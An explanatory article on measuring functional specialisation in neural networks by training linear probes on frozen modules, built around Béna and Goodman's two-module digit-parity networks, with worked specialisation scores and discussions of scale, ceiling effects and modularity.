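# Probing frozen neural networks to test whether their modules specialise by type of input

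## What does it mean for part of a network to specialise?

Functional specialisation is the degree to which one part of a neural network serves one kind of input, or one piece of the network's task, rather than the others. Researchers train most networks as a whole, without assigning roles to the parts, so they have to test for specialisation afterwards. They commonly freeze the trained network, train a small classifier on the output of each part, and compare how well each classifier recognises each kind of input. If the classifier for one part recognises dogs well and vehicles poorly, and the classifier for another part does the reverse, the natural conclusion is that the parts have specialised.

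A network that handled its sub-tasks in separate places would be easier to understand and adapt. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) therefore asked, in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, how far ordinary image classifiers do this. Neuroscientists have a similar interest, because they have long described the brain as a set of regions with distinct roles and are now less sure that this is right.

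### A network with two halves

An artificial neural network is made of many simple units, or neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes on a single number, its activation. A new input, such as a different picture, produces new activations from the same weights. During training, an algorithm compares the network's answer to an example with the correct answer, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this over many thousands of examples. Freezing the network means fixing its weights after this process, so that later training cannot change them.

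In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) used a small network made of two halves. The network receives two pictures of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection, and in the simplest version each half receives one of them. Within each half, all 25 neurons feed into one another, and the experimenters choose how many connections run between the halves. The network runs for a few time steps on each pair of pictures so that signals have time to cross from one half to the other.

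Each half is a module, meaning a part of a network that the researcher marks off in advance, regardless of what that part does.

The network must output the first of the two digits if they have the same parity (both odd or both even), and the second if they don't. For a 0 and a 3, the answer is 3. (The paper's formula pairs the cases the opposite way from its worked example, but this doesn't matter because Béna and Goodman trained the network to give both versions of the answer.) Choosing the right digit is the global task, and recognising each digit is a sub-task.

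In one tidy solution, the left half recognises the first digit, the right half recognises the second, and each sends the other a single signal indicating whether its digit is odd or even. Each half can then determine whether its own digit is the one to report. But training rewards only correct final answers, which untidy solutions can also produce. With enough connections between them, both halves might come to recognise both digits, or one half might do nearly all the computation.

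It is hard to find out which of these happened. One could test whether the left half can name the first digit alone, but as Béna and Goodman (2021) pointed out in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, it was never trained to do that and has always received signals from the other half. It will probably fail without some retraining, which would change the network being tested.

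Freezing and probing are a way round this. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a chosen label from the activations of a frozen network, or of one module. The term comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which used linear probes to compare layers, the successive stages of processing in a network. A test for specialisation applies probes to modules instead. A linear probe gives each possible label a score, which is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, and predicts the label with the highest score. For a half with 25 neurons and ten possible digits, the probe has 250 weights and ten constants. Only these numbers change while the probe learns, so the measurement doesn't alter the network.

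### Wiring and function

Structural modularity is the degree to which a network's connections lie within modules rather than between them. The usual measure, Q, is the share of connections within modules minus the share expected if the network were rewired at random, with each neuron keeping the same number of connections.

For two equal halves the sum is short. Let each half have n neurons, and let p, the connection fraction, be the share of all possible connections between the halves that exist. There are then 2n² connections inside the halves and 2pn² between them, so the share inside is 1/(1 + p). Random rewiring would put half of the connections inside. Hence

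Q = 1/(1 + p) − 1/2 = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p)).

Q ranges from 0, when every possible connection between the halves exists (p is 1), to a maximum of 1/2, when none does. Most of the scale covers networks with few of these connections. Two halves of 25 neurons have 625 possible connections in each direction. With about 60 of them, Q is already 0.41, and with only one it is 0.498. A network can therefore score high on Q while its halves can still exchange much more than the one signal the tidy solution needs.

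Anyone with the wiring diagram can compute Q without running the network. Functional specialisation concerns which part of the network does what, and it has no agreed formula. Béna and Goodman started from the work of the philosopher Jerry Fodor, whose book *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) described the kind of mental system he called a module. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009), Fodor listed nine features, including speed, automatic operation and a characteristic course of development in childhood, and counted a system as modular if it had most of them to an appreciable degree. Béna and Goodman took four properties from a later refinement of his account. Three clearly derive from Fodor's nine features. The fourth, that a module carries out only a sub-function of some larger function, is not listed separately among the nine, but it applies most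 directly to the digit network. The left half of that network recognises the first digit, which is only part of the global task.

A module is domain-specific if it processes only certain types of input. Fodor's candidates for such modules included systems for perceiving colour and recognising faces. In the digit network, the activations of a domain-specific left half would change with the first digit and stay much the same when only the second digit changes.

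Separate modifiability means that damage to one module leaves the others working. The idea is modelled on neurological patients who can no longer recognise faces but are otherwise cognitively normal. The corresponding experiment on a network is ablation, in which the researcher switches off a part and measures which abilities suffer. With the left half switched off, the network should fail on the first digit but still handle the second.

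The last property, information encapsulation, means that a module has restricted access to information from outside it. The standard example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make two lines of equal length look unequal, and the lines still look unequal to a viewer who has just measured them. Fodor regarded encapsulation as more or less essential to being a module. In the digit network, the experimenters largely determine encapsulation by choosing which pictures each half receives and how many connections run between the halves. Béna and Goodman therefore measure only the other three properties, using probing for the sub-function, correlations between activations for domain specificity, and ablation for separate modifiability.

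The four need not occur together. A half that receives both pictures is hardly encapsulated, but training might still lead it to handle only one of them.

### Two meanings of "input class"

Researchers test for specialisation by type of input in two settings, and use of the term "input class" can refer to either. In the first, a class is a category of image. The network receives one image at a time, and researchers ask whether, for example, one module responds to dogs and another to vehicles. Hod and colleagues studied networks of this kind. The networks had no predefined modules, so they used a clustering algorithm to sort the neurons into groups, then tested whether neurons in the same group responded to the same features. These neurons did so more reliably than neurons in random groups of the same size from the same layer, but only for features other than the class label. A group of neurons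 may therefore have something in common that doesn't match any of the categories people use to label the images.

In the second setting, a class is one of several inputs that are always shown together, such as the first digit or the second. The two meanings of "class" are easy to confuse here because digits also come in categories. A half of the network that specialises in the first digit has to recognise all ten of its possible values, whereas a half that specialised in sevens, wherever they appeared, would be specialised by category.

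Two digits can vary independently, so in a complete division of labour a module could carry everything about one digit and nothing about the other. Categories of a single image cannot be separated as completely, because a module that reliably tells dogs from everything else also carries some information about every vehicle, namely that it is not a dog.

### Information in bits

Phrases like "everything about one digit" have an exact meaning in information theory. The entropy of a variable is the average uncertainty about its value. If the possible values x have probabilities p(x), it is

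H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

measured in bits, and for N equally likely values it comes to log₂ N. A decimal digit with all ten values equally likely has an entropy of log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, as Phillips (2009), in *The Mathematics of Communication*, works out. Three yes-or-no questions can separate only eight possibilities and four can separate sixteen, so a figure between three and four is what one would expect. The parity of the same digit has two equally likely values and an entropy of 1 bit. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and the two figures become 2.30 and 0.69.)

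Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y),

where H(X | Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, once Y is known. Learning that a digit is odd leaves five possibilities, or log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits of uncertainty. The reduction from 3.32 is exactly 1 bit. If two variables are independent, their mutual information is zero.

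In the tidy solution, the left half carries 3.32 bits about the first digit and 1 bit about the second, which it gets from the other half's signal. That bit raises the chance of guessing the second digit correctly from one in ten to one in five. So even a perfect division of labour on this task leaves each half with a little information about the other half's digit.

The choice of training examples can also give each half of the network information about the other half's digit. Béna and Goodman's 2021 experiments left out every pair of equal digits and every pair in which the second digit was one more than the first (counting 0 as one more than 9), to balance the two parity cases. This leaves eight possible second digits for each first digit. If the remaining pairs are equally likely, either digit provides log₂ 10 − log₂ 8 = 0.32 bits of information about the other before any signal crosses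 between the halves.

These figures describe what an ideal observer could work out from a module's activations. Probe accuracy reflects what a particular type of classifier can extract, which may be far less than the mutual information. Alain and Bengio give the example of a picture of the savannah, which holds at most one bit of information about whether a lion is present, however many pixels it has. No later layer can hold more information about the lion than the picture does, yet their probes did better at deeper layers. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, a linear probe on the raw pixels was wrong 99% of the time, and a probe on the last block they tested was wrong 31% of the time. The pixels already contained the information, but in a form that a linear classifier could not use. Alain and Bengio compare this to an image file printed as hexadecimal code, which is no help to a person who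 needs to notice the lion quickly.

### Three claims about one module

The claim that the left half specialises in the first digit can mean any of three things. The weakest is that the left half contains information about the first digit. A stronger one is that it contains more of this information than the right half does. The third is that the network uses the left half's information about the first digit to produce its answer.

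One of these claims can be true while another is false. If both halves carry the full 3.32 bits about the first digit, the left half has no more information about it than the right. The network may still take its answer from the left half alone, in which case the claim about use is true and the comparative claim is false. The comparative claim can also be true when the claim about use is false. Suppose the left half's activations reflect how thick the pen stroke was in the first picture. Only the left half receives that picture, so it will contain more information about the stroke than the right half does, but the answer to the parity problem does not depend on stroke thickness.

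Each claim needs its own evidence. A probe that succeeds on the left half shows that the information is present there, which is what Alain and Bengio designed probes to test. A probe that fails is weaker evidence, because a different probe might have succeeded. Testing the comparative claim requires probes on both halves, trained and scored in the same way. Neither result shows that the network uses the information. Béna and Goodman illustrate this with an analogy from the neuroscientists Ralph Adolphs and David Anderson, in which someone who photographs a car's speedometer can read the speed but learns very little about what makes the car move.

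To test whether a network uses one of its parts, researchers have to interfere with the network, usually by ablation. Béna and Goodman cite work showing that damaging one part at a time can mislead researchers about causes, in both brains and artificial systems. Hod and colleagues call a group of neurons "important" if removing it harms the network's performance. Such harm is good evidence that the network relies on the group for something, but researchers have to compare the harm class by class to learn whether it relies on the group for dogs, or for the first digit.

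## How is a frozen module probed and scored?

To compare what two modules contain, a researcher freezes the trained network, runs labelled examples through all of it and records each module's activations. The researcher then trains each probe to predict one label from the activations of only one module, and scores it on examples that were not in its training set.

Each combination of module and sub-task needs its own probe. The digit network has two halves and two digits, so it needs four probes. Their accuracies form a table with a row for each module and a column for each sub-task, and a specialisation score summarises that table.

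### Training the probe

The two halves stay connected while the researcher records their activations, so the left half's activations reflect whatever the right half has sent it. If the right half sends a lot of information, a probe on the left half may be able to identify both digits. Cutting the connections first would mean testing a different network from the one that was trained.

Training the probe must not change the network, or the module would start learning the sub-task while the researcher was measuring it. Alain and Bengio prevented this, and compared their probes to thermometers that measure the temperature at many places at once without changing it. Most of their probes predicted the same set of classes as the network, but they noted that any other labels would also work. The test for specialisation depends on this, because its labels come from the sub-tasks rather than the global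 task.

Linear probes are now a common tool for studying language models. *LPASS* (2025) describes the usual setup, in which researchers place a probe after each layer and train it to predict a simple property of the input, such as the number of lines in a piece of code.

Probes are scored on held-out examples because a probe with enough inputs can memorise its training set. Alain and Bengio studied Inception v3, an image classifier whose early layers produce a few million numbers per picture. A single probe on all of them would take up several gigabytes, so they gave the probe a random subset. For ResNet-50, they pooled each feature over all positions in the image, which left one number per feature. They warned that without some such reduction, a probe might fit even random labels, which would make its training accuracy meaningless. Comparisons between modules of different sizes have a milder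 form of this problem, because the larger module gives its probe more inputs.

Training a linear probe in the standard way is a convex problem, so the probe can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the best solution. But it is only guaranteed to reach the best solution if it trains until it stops improving. In their 2021 experiments, Béna and Goodman trained each probe for five passes through the data at a fixed learning rate, and they acknowledged that the score depends on these choices. Researchers should at least use the same settings for every module and sub-task.

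Those experiments also restricted what the probe could read. Each half had 100 neurons, and Béna and Goodman put a bottleneck layer of five neurons between each half and its output. After training on the parity problem, they froze everything except the connections from those five neurons to the ten possible answers. They reset these connections and retrained them to name one of the digits. The probe had 60 adjustable numbers, compared with 1,010 for a linear probe on the whole half. They restricted the probe because one that read all 100 neurons performed very well even when the connections within the half were random and untrained. In the 2025 paper, Béna and Goodman made the bottleneck layer optional and trained a separate network on the activations of each module.

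### The specialisation score

Béna and Goodman number both the modules and the digits 0 and 1. "Digit 0" is therefore the first of the two digits, whatever its value, and module 0 can stand for the left half. Let M(m, k) be the accuracy of the probe that reads digit k from module m, and let b be the accuracy of guessing, which is 0.1 for ten equally likely digits. The 2025 score first rescales each accuracy so that guessing counts as 0 and perfect performance as 1:

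N(m, k) = (M(m, k) − b) / (1 − b).

For each module, it then takes the difference between the two digits:

Fₘ = N(m, 0) − N(m, 1).

This is 1 for a module from which the probes can read only digit 0, and −1 for one from which they can read only digit 1. The score for the whole network is

F = |F₀ − F₁| / 2.

Suppose the probes on the left half reach 0.95 and 0.40, and those on the right half 0.30 and 0.90.

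| | Digit 0: accuracy | Digit 0: rescaled | Digit 1: accuracy | Digit 1: rescaled | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left half (module 0) | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.33 | F₀ = 0.61 |
| Right half (module 1) | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.89 | F₁ = −0.67 |

F is half the distance between 0.61 and −0.67, or 0.64.

The absolute value makes F the same whichever half takes which digit. This is useful when both halves receive both pictures, because nothing then determines in advance how they will divide the work. Because of the subtraction inside it, F measures the division of labour between the halves, not the selectivity of each half. If the probes on both halves scored 0.95 on the first digit and 0.40 on the second, each half would strongly favour the first digit, but F would be 0.

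If the probes can read the parity signal, a network that solves the parity problem in the tidy way can reach an F of at most 0.89, rather than 1. Knowing the parity of the other half's digit is enough to predict that digit with an accuracy of 0.2, or 0.11 after rescaling.

When guessing is equally accurate for both digits, b cancels out of the subtraction, so the rescaling only divides the difference in raw accuracy by 0.9 to give Fₘ. The rescaling would matter more if the sub-tasks had different chance levels. For example, an accuracy of 0.55 is well above chance for naming a digit (0.50 after rescaling) but only slightly above chance for telling odd from even (0.10).

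Béna and Goodman's 2021 score gives each module a separate number. It divides the difference between the two accuracies by their sum:

(own digit − other digit) / (own digit + other digit).

With the same figures, the left half scores 0.55/1.35 = 0.41 and the right half scores 0.60/1.20 = 0.50. These are lower than 0.61 and 0.67 partly because the formula does not correct for guessing. A probe with no information about the other digit still names it correctly one time in ten, so the highest score a module should reach is 0.9/1.1 = 0.82, although the nominal maximum is 1.

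The 2021 score also depends only on the ratio of the two accuracies. A module with accuracies of 0.80 and 0.40 scores 0.33, and so does one with accuracies of 0.20 and 0.10, even though the second module's probes can barely identify one digit and cannot identify the other. The 2025 formula gives the first module 0.44 and the second 0.11.

Both versions of the score give 0 to a module that is good at both digits and to one that is bad at both. Béna and Goodman (2021) therefore published the raw accuracies alongside the scores. The accuracies showed that their low scores did not come from modules that were bad at both digits.

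### Specialisation as an interaction

In statistics, two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. F measures an interaction between module and input class. Written out in terms of the original accuracies, it is

F = |[M(0, 0) − M(0, 1)] − [M(1, 0) − M(1, 1)]| / (2(1 − b)),

which is a difference between two differences, divided by a constant. Anything that raises or lowers a whole row or a whole column of the table by the same amount cancels out.

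This is easier to see with categories of image than with digits. Imagine a network that receives one picture at a time, and suppose that probes on two of its modules, A and B, recognise cats and trucks with the following accuracies. (The values of F here leave out the rescaling for chance.)

| | Cats | Trucks | Cats minus trucks | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No specialisation: A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | |
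| No specialisation: B | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Specialisation: A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | |
| Specialisation: B | 0.65 | 0.85 | −0.20 | 0.25 |

In the upper pair, module A specialises in neither cats nor trucks. It scores 0.20 higher than B on both, perhaps because it is larger, and both modules score 0.10 lower on trucks than on cats. These two differences account for all four numbers. Looking only at module A could wrongly suggest that it specialises in cats, because it scores higher on them than on trucks. Looking only at the trucks column could wrongly suggest that A specialises in trucks, because it beats B there. In the lower pair, an overall difference between modules and an overall difference between inputs can't account for the scores, because A is better for cats and B is better for trucks.

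Real tables often fall between these extremes, and then the answer can depend on the scale of measurement. Suppose A scores 0.90 on cats and 0.75 on trucks, while B scores 0.75 and 0.50. A's accuracy is 0.15 lower on trucks than on cats, and B's is 0.25 lower, so F is 0.05 and there is an interaction. But the same accuracies can be written as odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. A's odds are 9 to 1 on cats and 3 to 1 on trucks, while B's are 3 to 1 and 1 to 1. Both modules' odds are three times as high on cats as on trucks, so there is no interaction when the odds are compared by ratio.

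Psychologists know this problem from research on memory. *Discourse on measurement* gives an example in which two influences have additive effects on the strength of a memory but interact in their effect on the probability of recall, because probability doesn't rise in a straight line with strength. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect* makes the same point about probabilities in general, which, like probe accuracy, cannot go below 0 or above 1.

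Some interactions survive every change of scale that keeps the values in the same order. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* gives the rule from measurement theory: such a change can remove an interaction if and only if the lines on a graph of the results do not cross. Similarly, in genetics, a gene that raises a trait in one environment and lowers it in another interacts with the environment on any scale, according to *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*. The interaction between the modules that scored 0.90 and 0.60 against 0.65 and 0.85 also remains, since A leads on cats and B on trucks on any such scale.

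A crossing can also take a weaker form. Suppose A scores 0.90 on cats and 0.80 on trucks, while B scores 0.60 and 0.70. A does better on cats than on trucks, and B does the reverse, so F is 0.10 and no rescaling will remove the interaction. But A still beats B on trucks, so it would be false to say that B contains more information about trucks than A does. Because F alone can't be used to tell which module scores higher on trucks, a researcher who wants to make that comparison also has to compare the scores within each column of the table.

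### Accuracies near the ceiling

The upper limit on accuracy can cause two opposite problems, one of which is hiding a difference between modules. Suppose the left half of the digit network scores 0.99 on the first digit and 0.97 on the second, and the right half does the reverse. F is 0.02/0.9, or about 0.02, which looks like no specialisation. Yet each half's probe makes three times as many mistakes on one digit as on the other. The odds of a correct answer are 99 to 1 on one digit and about 32 to 1 on the other, which differ by a factor of about three. Accuracies of 0.75 and 0.50 also differ by a factor of three in the odds, but they would give an F of 0.28.

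The low score is at least partly accurate. Probes can identify either digit from either half nearly every time, so both halves contain almost all the information about both digits. The halves could still differ in ways that a harder test would reveal.

Repeating the measurement won't correct this. *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor* simulated data near a ceiling or a floor and found that the difference between two groups shrank towards zero while its confidence interval narrowed. Equivalence tests then favoured the conclusion that the groups were the same. A researcher with two modules scoring near 0.99 could similarly get a very precise estimate of almost no specialisation.

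The ceiling can also create an interaction. Suppose module B scores 0.90 on cats and 0.60 on trucks, and a larger module A scores 0.90 on trucks. A leads by 0.30 on trucks, but it would need an accuracy of 1.20 to lead by as much on cats. Even if A reaches 0.99 on cats, F is about 0.11, perhaps only because A is better overall. *Testing Interactions in Multinomial Processing Tree Models* describes this distortion for models whose parameters are probabilities. It recommends comparing ratios instead of differences, because strong overall effects otherwise produce artificial interactions.

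Using the logarithm of the odds instead of accuracy reduces both distortions, but the odds are infinite for a perfect probe and depend on only a few mistakes when accuracy is nearly perfect. With 100 test pictures, accuracies of 0.99 and 0.97 differ by only two mistakes, which chance could easily produce. It is usually better to make the test harder, for example by limiting what the probe can read, as Béna and Goodman did with five neurons. If the accuracies are still nearly perfect, one can report the result on both scales and trust it only if it holds on both.

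### Many modules and many categories

A single F is not enough when there are more than two modules or classes. Researchers commonly train one probe per module to choose among all the categories, then record its recall for each category, which is the share of that category's test images that the probe labels correctly. Recall will be higher for categories that are easy for every module and for modules that are good at every category. Subtracting the row average and the column average from each entry in the table of recalls, then adding the average of the whole table, removes both effects and leaves the interaction between module and category.

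In the following invented example, the remainder stands in brackets after each recall.

| | Dogs | Birds | Vehicles | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Module A | 0.93 (+0.08) | 0.78 (−0.02) | 0.69 (−0.06) | 0.80 |
| Module B | 0.70 (−0.05) | 0.69 (−0.01) | 0.71 (+0.06) | 0.70 |
| Module C | 0.62 (−0.03) | 0.63 (+0.03) | 0.55 (0.00) | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Module A has the highest recall for dogs and also the largest remainder, so it arguably specialises in them. Module B looks uniform, with a recall of about 0.70 for every category, but vehicles are the hardest category and B recognises them best of the three. Module C does better on birds than its overall level would predict, but both of the other modules recognise birds better.

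A single F can summarise the four remainders in a two-by-two table because they differ only in sign. A three-by-three table has four independent remainders, and a table of eight modules by 100 categories has 693, so any single score for such a table leaves out most of the pattern.

Recall can also mislead, because a probe that answers "dog" whenever it is in doubt will have high recall for dogs and low recall for everything else, which looks like specialisation in dogs. Comparing categories two at a time avoids part of this problem. Tangtartharakul and Storrs (2026), in *Beyond Routing*, did this for mixture-of-experts networks, which contain parallel sub-networks called experts and a router that chooses which of them process each image. For each expert, they trained a separate linear classifier on every pair of categories. Ten categories make 45 pairs, so a network with four experts needs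 180 classifiers. Chance performance is 0.5 for each.

They scored each classifier by five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. They also reported balanced accuracy, the average of the recalls for the two categories. A classifier that always chose the more common category would score 0.5 on this measure, however unequal the categories were in size.

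Other researchers score tables of this shape without probes. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) extracted parts of trained networks that it associated with particular rules, measured the relative accuracy of each part on every rule, and averaged the results over independently trained networks. It then normalised each row. If each row holds one part, this removes differences in overall quality between the parts, but a rule that is easy for all of them will still score high in every row.

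Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, reduced the whole table to one number. Their image classifiers switch on one module of a layer for each picture, and they computed the mutual information between the category of the picture and the module that the network selected:

I(C; Z) = Σ p(c, k) log [p(c, k) / (p(c) p(k))].

Here p(c, k) is the share of pictures that belong to category c and go to module k, while p(c) and p(k) are the overall shares of that category and that module. A module that receives the same large share of every category adds nothing to the total, and neither does a common category that spreads over the modules in the usual proportions. Like F, the formula removes row and column effects, but by division instead of subtraction. With four equally used modules, the maximum is 2 bits, reached when the category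 alone determines the module. The total measures only which module the network selects, so a probe might still find plenty of information about dogs in a module that the network rarely selects for them.

### Repeats and uncertainty

A specialisation score varies for several reasons, and each needs a different kind of repeat measurement. The choice of test images is the easiest to deal with. A recall of 0.80 measured on 800 images, the number per category in one of Tangtartharakul and Storrs's test sets, has a standard error of about 0.014. In the table of dogs, birds and vehicles, that would give each remainder a standard error of roughly 0.01, so chance could explain module B's −0.01 but not module A's +0.08. Since all the modules usually process the same test images, their errors tend to be correlated. A researcher can allow for this by repeatedly resampling the test images and recalculating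 the whole score each time.

Two networks with the same design and training data can divide work among their modules differently because they started from different random weights. A claim about a kind of network therefore needs several networks, each trained from a different random start and given new probes. A larger test set cannot show whether another network would give the same result, and training more probes on the same frozen network only shows how much the probes vary.

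Tangtartharakul and Storrs trained ten networks for each number of experts. In their 2025 paper, Béna and Goodman plot average specialisation with a band for the standard error. A preprint of that paper is inconsistent about how many times they repeated the training for one plot, giving ten random starts in the text but five experiments in the caption. For the same spread of results, the standard error from five networks is about 1.4 times that from ten.

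An average can also hide differences between networks. If half of the networks divide the work completely and the others don't divide it at all, the average F is 0.5, even though no network scores close to that. Plotting each network as a separate point shows the split.

Taking the absolute value also introduces a bias, because F cannot be negative and random variation therefore raises its average. If there were no specialisation, but (F₀ − F₁)/2 varied around zero from network to network with a standard deviation of 0.05, the average F would still be about 0.04. When the left half always receives the first digit, the researcher can reduce this bias by averaging F₀ − F₁ with its sign and taking the absolute value only at the end.

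That remedy fails when every module receives every input, because module 0 in one network need not correspond to module 0 in another. Averaging the networks' tables entry by entry could then cancel out strong specialisation. One can either calculate each network's score before averaging or match the modules across networks first. Tangtartharakul and Storrs matched the modules. They passed 1,854 reference images through their networks, measured the distance between each expert's activations for every pair of images, and grouped experts from different networks that had similar patterns of distances.

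## What did probes find in networks built from two modules?

In Béna and Goodman's networks, the two modules usually shared far more information than the task required. Probes found clear specialisation only when very few connections ran between the modules. Even with a modularity (Q) of 0.35, which is high given the maximum of 0.5, a network could show little or no specialisation.

Béna and Goodman first reported this in 2021, for networks with 100 neurons in each half. In the main experiment of their 2025 paper, they used 25 neurons in each half, which is enough to solve the task but leaves little spare capacity. They then varied the inputs, the outputs and the size of the halves to see what else affects specialisation.

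### How the two halves produce one answer

If each half of the network identifies only its own digit, the halves need to exchange just one bit in each direction. For example, if the pictures show a 4 and a 9, the left half needs to receive only whether the other digit is odd or even, because the right half will give the answer.

The network also needs a way to answer using only one of its halves. In the 2021 experiments and the main 2025 experiment, each half has its own ten outputs, one for each digit. The network's answer comes from whichever half produces the largest output. Béna and Goodman treat the size of an output as a measure of certainty.

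At each time step, a half updates its activations from its picture, its own previous activations and those of the other half. In the 2021 version the rule is

hₜ = tanh(W₁x + W₂hₜ₋₁ + W₃h′ₜ₋₁ + b),

where x is the picture, h and h′ are the activations of this half and the other half, the Ws are tables of weights, b is a set of constants, and tanh squeezes each result into the range from −1 to 1. A signal takes one step to cross between the halves. The 2021 networks ran for five steps, and the 2025 networks for between two and five.

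The connection fraction p sets how many entries of W₃ can be nonzero. In the 2021 experiments, training could also move these connections. When a connection's weight reached zero, the training algorithm removed it and added another at random, so the total number stayed fixed. Béna and Goodman found that this greatly improved the performance of the most sparsely connected networks.

The sparsest networks had a single connection in each direction between the modules. Even one connection can carry more than one bit, because it sends a new number at each step, and that number can take many values. So every network in these experiments had room to send more than parity.

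### Ablation, correlation and weight masks

No single measure of specialisation is entirely satisfactory, so Béna and Goodman compared probing with other measures. Each produces the same kind of table as probing.

For the 2025 ablation measure, Béna and Goodman trained one readout to name the digits from the activations of both halves of a frozen network. They then masked all the activations of one half and recorded how much worse the readout did on each digit. If masking the left half makes the readout much worse on the first digit but not on the second, the left half counts as specialised in the first.

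This is weaker evidence about how the network uses each half than the word "ablation" suggests. The readout whose accuracy drops is a probe trained to identify digits after the network had finished training. The result shows which half the probe got its information from, but the network's own outputs could depend on the halves differently. Masking a half and checking the network's answers to the parity problem would be more direct, but harder to interpret. The masked half could no longer signal parity, so the network might make mistakes even when the answer was the other half's digit.

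The correlation measure needs no extra training. It compares a half's activations on pairs of examples that have one digit in common. Suppose the first digit is a 7 in both examples, and the second is a 2 in one and a 5 in the other. If the left half depends only on the first digit, its activations should be similar but not identical, because the two 7s are handwritten differently. The Pearson correlation coefficient measures this similarity, with 1 for a perfect match in pattern. The 2025 version then corrects for the average correlation over all pairs of examples, just as the probe score corrects for guessing. If that average is 0.20, a correlation of 0.80 for examples that share the first digit becomes (0.80 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20) = 0.75. If examples that share the second digit correlate at 0.24, the corrected figure is 0.05, and the left half's score is the difference, 0.70.

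In 2021, Béna and Goodman used weight masks instead of ablation. A weight mask switches off most of a network's weights and leaves the rest at their trained values. An algorithm gives every weight a score, keeps the top 5%, and adjusts the scores until the surviving weights do as well as possible at naming one chosen digit. They then measured the share of surviving weights in each half. If the left half contains 90% of the weights kept for the first digit but only 20% of those kept for the second, their formula gives that half a value of (0.90 − 0.20)/(0.90 + 0.20) = 0.64.

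Weight masks can find working sub-networks even inside random networks, so Béna and Goodman checked that the masks did substantially better on trained ones. Their choice to keep 5% of the weights is more of a problem. It was the largest share for which, in the most sparsely connected network, every weight kept for a digit lay in that digit's own half. This guaranteed that the measure would reach its maximum in that network, so only the way it changes as connections become sparser counts as a finding.

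### Specialisation and the number of connections

All the measures rose as the halves became more separate, but they rose steeply only near the maximum of Q. In 2021, the probe and correlation measures started to rise only after Q passed 0.49, which corresponds to a p below 0.01. The weight-mask measure rose from the start, but only slightly until Q reached about 0.4. In 2025, Béna and Goodman found only weak specialisation in networks with a Q above 0.4, followed by a sharp rise close to 0.5.

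The rise looks sharp partly because of how Q works, as its values for the two sizes of network show.

| Connections in each direction | Q with 25 neurons per half | Q with 100 neurons per half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.498 | 0.4999 |
| 10 | 0.484 | 0.499 |
| 100 | 0.362 | 0.490 |
| 625 | 0 | 0.441 |
| 10,000 | not possible | 0 |

In the larger network, going from 100 connections to one is a hundredfold reduction, but it covers only the last 0.01 of the Q scale. Anything that changed steadily over that range would appear to change abruptly when plotted against Q. The 2025 paper also plots specialisation against p on a logarithmic axis, where Béna and Goodman say the relationship is clearer.

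A threshold in Q also corresponds to different numbers of connections in networks of different sizes. A Q of 0.49 allows about 100 connections in each direction between halves of 100 neurons, but only about six between halves of 25. If specialisation depends on how much information one half can send the other, the number of connections should be a better guide than Q, and the later experiments with separate inputs support this.

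Even so, a high Q doesn't show that a network's halves have specialised, since both can still hold information about both digits. Béna and Goodman conclude that neuroscientists who find structural modules in a brain shouldn't assume that these modules have specialised functions. They add that engineers who want specialised modules may need more than sparse wiring. They also say that Q may not be the best measure of structural modularity, and that they did not systematically try alternatives.

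The parity problem may explain why the threshold is so extreme. In 2021, Béna and Goodman pointed out that the halves need to exchange only one bit, so even a few connections provide more than enough capacity. A task that required more communication might shift the threshold. They proposed testing this with a task in which the experimenter could set how much information the halves must exchange, but the 2025 experiments still used the parity problem.

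The agreement between the measures also adds little evidence about which half the network uses for what. The probing, ablation and correlation measures used in 2025 all depended on what each half's activations revealed about each digit. When information about the second digit leaks into the left half, a probe can read it there, a joint readout can use it, and the left half's activations change whenever the second digit does. All three scores should then fall together. Their agreement does make it unlikely that the result is a quirk of one formula.

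### High scores from networks that barely cooperate

In the 2025 experiments, the most specialised networks were the worst at the task. Béna and Goodman report in the supplement to a preprint of the paper that networks with the sparsest connections reached only about 60% accuracy, which they call slightly above chance.

They can't mean the 10% from guessing one of ten digits at random. A network that recognised both digits perfectly but never compared their parities could score 60% by always reporting the second digit. That answer is right whenever the parities differ, which is half the time, and also when the two digits are equal, which is another 10% of cases if the digits vary independently. Always reporting the first digit would give 50%.

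The rule for choosing between the halves could raise a network's accuracy further, even with no connections between them. Suppose the left half's largest output is 4 when the first digit is odd and 2 when it is even, while the right half's is 3 when the second digit is odd and 1 when it is even. The left half then correctly wins when both digits are odd or both are even, and the right half correctly wins when only the second digit is odd. The network chooses the wrong half only when the first digit is odd and the second is even, so it is right 75% of the time. Béna and Goodman chose this rule to prevent the halves from communicating at the output, but comparing how certain the two halves are evidently still combines some information about both digits.

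An accuracy of 60% is therefore not evidence that the halves were cooperating. A high F from such a network shows that each half encodes its own digit and little about the other, which is also what one would expect if the halves had failed to exchange anything useful. As the number of connections grew, accuracy rose but specialisation fell, whereas a network that divided the work cleanly would have a high F and answer nearly every problem correctly. Béna and Goodman attribute the rise in accuracy to the additional parameters. They regard the difficulty of the task as an advantage, because a network with spare capacity would be under less pressure to divide the work.

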